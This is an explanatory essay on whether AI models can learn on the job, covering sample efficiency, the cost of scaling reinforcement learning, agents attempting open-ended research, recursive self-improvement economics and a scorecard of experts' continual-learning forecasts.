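The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap between people and deep learning comes from unfair comparisons. People seem to learn quickly partly because of what they already know. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move. The post cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who changed a simple video game so that familiar things such as ladders and enemies were no longer recognizable. People took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered one.

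The post also describes EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and practises inside it. After the equivalent of two hours of play, its average score across a set of Atari games was above the human baseline, although it did badly on some games that require long exploration. Developers haven't generally applied this technique to language models, because nobody has a learned simulator of the world good enough to practise in.

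Byrnes, replying in the comments, thinks that practice inside the program's own model should count too. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would consider that number just as important if all but 100 of the games had been simulated inside its model. He also denies that prior experience alone explains the driving comparison, arguing that no known general algorithm could produce a competent driver from 18 years of varied experience followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. The post's author agrees that a few ideas are missing but gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving, which would still be far more practice than a teenager gets.

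The scaling reply depends less on the exact ratio than on where data is scarce. Training can be 50,000 times less efficient than human learning and still work for something that appears all over the internet, but not for the biologist's slides, because her laboratory will never prepare enough of them. A model with good prior knowledge may need only a few slides if it learns from them in context, which is why the post counts in-context learning as evidence that the gap is smaller than it looks.

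### The cost of more reinforcement learning

The scaling reply also depends on developers being able to afford much more training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare training a reasoning model longer with reinforcement learning against letting it write more reasoning before it answers. To match the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer, developers typically needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If the same relationship holds throughout, the training required grows with the square of the computation per answer it replaces, so ten times as much training gives the same gain as only about 3.2 times as much reasoning.

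Ord thinks such huge increases were possible only because reinforcement learning started from a very low base. Suppose that pretraining uses 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning uses one. Increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold raises the total from 101 to 200, roughly doubling it. Another 100-fold increase raises the total to 10,100, about 50 times as much. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. This weakens the claim that companies can pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

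Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Both points are fair. Ord's ratio describes one company's models at one stage, and a better training method could change it.

His other calculation concerns how much a model can learn from each attempt. In Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates that in pretraining, each token gives a model about three bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, the model may write a million tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, that result carries this many bits:

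information = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives a model the most information, one bit on average, when its chance of passing is 50%. At 99%, the result gives only 0.08 bits. A task that takes a million tokens therefore provides at most a millionth of a bit per token, roughly a million times less than pretraining, and the gap grows as tasks get longer.

Ord warns against reading too much into these figures. They are upper limits, and a bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. Developers can also use more information from an attempt than whether it passed or failed, as in the self-distillation methods described earlier.

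The calculation may still help explain what kind of skill reinforcement learning produces. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks they train on but improves little else. DeepMind's early Atari programs became far better than people at single games, yet training on one game usually made a program worse at learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, made models better at thousands of things that nobody had chosen. If Ord is right, the scaling reply relies on the stage of training whose skills transfer least to other tasks. Language models start from broad pretraining, though, so they may transfer skills better than the Atari programs did.

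### Can fixed models find the missing method?

Even if more training can't make up for the lack of online learning, models with fixed weights may help to invent it, and Kokotajlo expects this to work. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) thought that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a model below the frontier. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has already helped to post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

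In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a harder kind of research. They gave each of two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

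The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. They proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course again, and finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

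The agents' response to criticism is the most relevant result here. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the problems that the human graders later raised and never recommended acceptance. The agents had this feedback in their context over dozens of revisions, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and didn't rethink the research. Patel's editors were good at using feedback in the way these agents failed to.

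A test of two papers can't show how often agents would fail. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Stronger models have come out since. The test also doesn't show that fixed weights caused the failures, because more training might improve a model's judgement about what counts as good research.

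Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's help with AI research could speed up progress by itself, with no growth in human staff or computing power. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable models, which help with the search. Progress keeps accelerating if:

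a + b × c > 1

A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of discovery by *a* per cent and raises model capability by *c* per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in capability raises the rate of discovery by *b* per cent. The total effect of better algorithms on the rate of discovery is therefore *a* + *bc*. With made-up values of *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the total is 0.8, so growth slows as the easy ideas run out. If *b* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

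Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived has been 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain compounds to make research about 2.4 times as productive, and a 15 per cent gain about four times. They stress that the data is poor and that the effect seems to be growing, so they don't rule out such an acceleration soon.

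*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds that growth can't shoot towards infinity unless the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. That is hard to imagine if researchers can judge a learning method only after testing it in a job for six months.

But the fallback needs only one discovery, not an explosion, and models might help to make that discovery while human staff and computing power also keep growing. A result below 15 per cent therefore doesn't refute the fallback. A result above 15 per cent wouldn't prove it either, because Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. For example, models could rapidly get better at making training cheaper while hardly improving at editing podcasts.

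Reed doubts that automated researchers confined to a data centre could invent a good method of continual learning, because they would lack a varied set of real problems on which to compare methods. This seems too strong. Asawa and colleagues' benchmark already lets researchers compare learning methods on related tasks, and a subject withheld from training, such as linear algebra, would give a model something new to study inside the data centre. Reed's objection applies more strongly to the kind of learning that Patel wants. Testing whether a method can turn a newcomer into a trusted editor requires keeping the model in a job for months and asking the host what he thinks of its work.

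## What have researchers predicted, and how have the predictions fared?

Patel made one of the most precise public forecasts of continual learning in June 2025. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he would bet at even odds that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, an AI video editor would, after six months, understand him and his audience as well as a human editor would. GPT-1 had come out seven years earlier, and he thought another seven might be long enough to find a way for models to learn on the job.

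Kokotajlo replied that this was their only serious disagreement, since he gave the same ability an even chance by the end of 2028. Neither date has come, and the wait so far says little about who is right. Suppose that the chance of a breakthrough stays constant over time. If the ability has an even chance of arriving within T years, its chance of arriving within the first t years is:

1 − 2^(−t/T)

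From June 2025 to December 2026, t is 1.5 years. Patel's forecast (T = 7.5) gives an 87 per cent chance of no success by now, and Kokotajlo's (T = 3.5) gives 74 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now favour Patel's by only 54 to 46. Even that probably favours Patel too much, because Kokotajlo expects most of the progress to come late, once AI has sped up research.

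### Forecasts for 2026

Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as predicting on the podcast No Priors that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel was less optimistic. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which developers are still improving.

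In May 2026, Anthropic released a preview of a feature called "dreaming". According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the feature runs on a schedule, looks for patterns in an agent's past sessions and tidies the agent's stored memories. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) adds that it aims to identify recurring mistakes. Patel uses the same word for a much more ambitious process, in which a model practises in simulations it has built and then updates its weights.

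A start-up called Trajectory comes closer to what he has in mind. Inc. Russia reports that customers connect an open model to their work software, and the platform retrains the model on feedback about its performance. Askhoma's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* points out that critics could deny this is true continual learning, because the models update only once a week. The company hopes to move to daily updates.

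Patel's forecast for 2026 was therefore roughly right, although the product sold as continual learning came from a start-up and Anthropic used another name. In June he also observed that no one had yet shipped models that learn different things online for different users. Trajectory now does this, though for companies rather than individuals, and its customer list doesn't show how much the models improve.

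Douglas's prediction looks wrong, with less than a month to go. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August, still treats working continual learning as a future development. In October, Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI* described models as frozen once their makers release them. (It suggests that probably only safety concerns hold the laboratories back, which overlooks the technical obstacles.) But Douglas apparently never said what would fulfill his prediction, and an assistant that remembers when a manager's financial year begins might already be enough.

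Douglas and Bricken had also told Patel to expect reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user would be able to say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search emails and orders, chase missing invoices and submit the form. Patel bet against this and gave even odds that an agent could handle taxes this way for a small business like his by 2028. In June 2026 he still thought progress on computer use was slow.

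### Amodei's forecasts

People often cite Amodei as saying that continual learning is easier than it looks. In an interview released on 30 July 2025, he cautiously said that "we already have maybe some evidence" for this view, according to The Singju Post's transcript (2025). Transformer's version omits the "maybe" and dates the remark to August. He said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but had turned out to need only reinforcement learning and room for the model to write things down. He thought continual learning would likewise be solved by scale "plus a slightly different way of thinking about things". He gave no date and didn't say how different the thinking would have to be, so it is hard to imagine an event that would prove him wrong.

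Amodei's forecasts in February 2026 were easier to check. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, he saw a "good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two. He also guessed there was about a 50/50 chance that within one to three years an AI could match a video editor who had worked for Patel for six months, and he was at least 95 per cent sure this would happen within ten years.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
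|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken: reliable computer-use agents | By June 2025 | End of 2026 | Progress still slow in June |
| Douglas: continual learning solved satisfactorily | December 2025 | End of 2026 | Probably wrong |
| Patel: laboratories release something they call continual learning | December 2025 | End of 2026 | Roughly right |
| Amodei: a "good chance" of solving continual learning | February 2026 | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Open |
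| Kokotajlo: even chance of human-like learning on the job | June 2025 | End of 2028 | Open |
| Amodei: even chance of an AI video editor | February 2026 | Early 2027 to early 2029 | Open |
| Patel: even chance of human-like learning on the job | June 2025 | 2032 | Open |

Amodei's forecasts on other questions show how a prediction can come true and still mislead people. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years an hour's conversation with an AI would be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person. Patel agrees that this happened, but he had assumed that such a system could also do much white-collar work. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic and some other companies, but that people wrongly took it to mean that 90 per cent of programmers would lose their jobs. Even the claim about code is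 hard to confirm. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, which leaves open whether the share reached 90 per cent.

### Mistakes on both sides

Sceptics have also made wrong predictions, mostly about what models with fixed weights could do. ARC Prize, for instance, wrongly expected people to keep their advantage over AI in its games. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

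Patel wrote in a footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that he didn't think anyone could build up new skills by passing themselves notes. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was getting better at *Earthborne Rangers* with practice, using notes to carry lessons from one game to the next. That contradicts the strongest version of his claim, though improving at one board game is much less than learning a job.

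He also expected that models would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but revenue is growing sooner than that. In August 2026, Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. Together that is over $100 billion a year from models whose weights mostly don't change in use. This fits another claim Amodei made in July 2025, that ten million Nobel Prize-winning biologists would still make many breakthroughs even if they could never absorb anything new.

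But models' usefulness hasn't always risen as fast as their scores. Amodei recalled that models' results on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in 15 months, yet Patel still couldn't have a model do his taxes. Patel wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predicted. A year later, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, described GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model, as more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. That is one reviewer's impression, but Mowshowitz is usually more optimistic than Patel about what current models can do.

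### Experts who are harder to pin down

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a major update to the algorithms behind language models. Transformer quotes him as saying that continual learning is "three or four or five" big papers away. That estimate doesn't give a date, but Patel titled his interview with Karpathy *AGI is still a decade away*.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever predicted to Patel that a system that can learn as well as a person would arrive in five to twenty years. In the speech reported in TechRadar's *Quote of the day*, he said AI will one day be able to do everything people can, but he gave no date, so the passage of time can't prove that prediction wrong.

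In July 2025, an interviewer told Amodei that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks AGI might need a couple of new techniques. Amodei replied that Anthropic develops new techniques every day and that each version of Claude includes improvements to its architecture, data and training. The two men may not disagree if Hassabis would count those improvements, but they probably do if he means an advance as large as the transformer.

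Surveys include many more people but have the same problem. The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, from a scientific society for AI, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Many supporters of premise 4 would agree with that majority, but so could someone who expects an ordinary transformer to reach AGI once developers find a better way to train it. The answer also depends on whether a respondent counts reinforcement learning or memory files as part of the current approach.

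The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, by 2047. Together, the experts' two medians imply a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent by 2050. These dates are late partly because the definition of AGI is demanding. AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that could learn most of these jobs but not all of them would not qualify.

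Neither question mentions continual learning. Somebody might answer 2050 because they think models can't learn on the job, or because they expect trouble with robotics, regulation or chip supply. The totals don't separate these reasons, so the surveys can't show which premise of the argument specialists accept. They do show that many specialists doubt AGI is close, which counts against treating the laboratories' forecasts as a consensus.

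### Who benefits from the forecasts?

Amodei says that continual learning is coming soon and that language models can transform the economy without it. He may be sincere and well informed, but both claims would please investors in his company, Anthropic, which had raised nearly $20 billion by July 2025.

Skeptics can also have a financial interest in their predictions. Sutton, who thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, has co-founded a company to build the rest, according to an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia also led a $45 million investment in Trajectory that valued the 18-person company at $300 million. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm. Radical Ventures lists the "self-evolving models" of Writer, a company it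 has invested in, among the first commercial uses of continual learning. Sutskever runs a competitor to the laboratories whose methods he considers insufficient.

Patel earns his living from a podcast, and strong opinions about AI attract listeners. But one sponsor of his interview with Amodei sells reinforcement learning environments, and Patel has argued that a model that could really learn would make much of the training in such environments pointless.

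### The same job, two dates

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two forecasts from late November of whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50 per cent, and the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for video games. Many of those games take dozens of hours and have unfamiliar rules, so beating them would test learning over a longer period than ARC-AGI-3 does.

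Patel's video editor is an even better test, because he and Amodei mean the same job and the same six months. The AI would have had to start work around August 2026 to meet Amodei's earliest date, early 2027, and could start as late as August 2028 to meet his latest. Patel could then give the same interviews to the AI and to an equally experienced human editor, and choose between the results without knowing which was which. If he still preferred the human's work in early 2029, Amodei's hunch would have been wrong. A win for the AI would suggest that 2032 was too cautious. It might not settle the dispute about weights, though, because Amodei expects the AI to learn the job largely by looking through Patel's old interviews and past edits and asking his staff questions.
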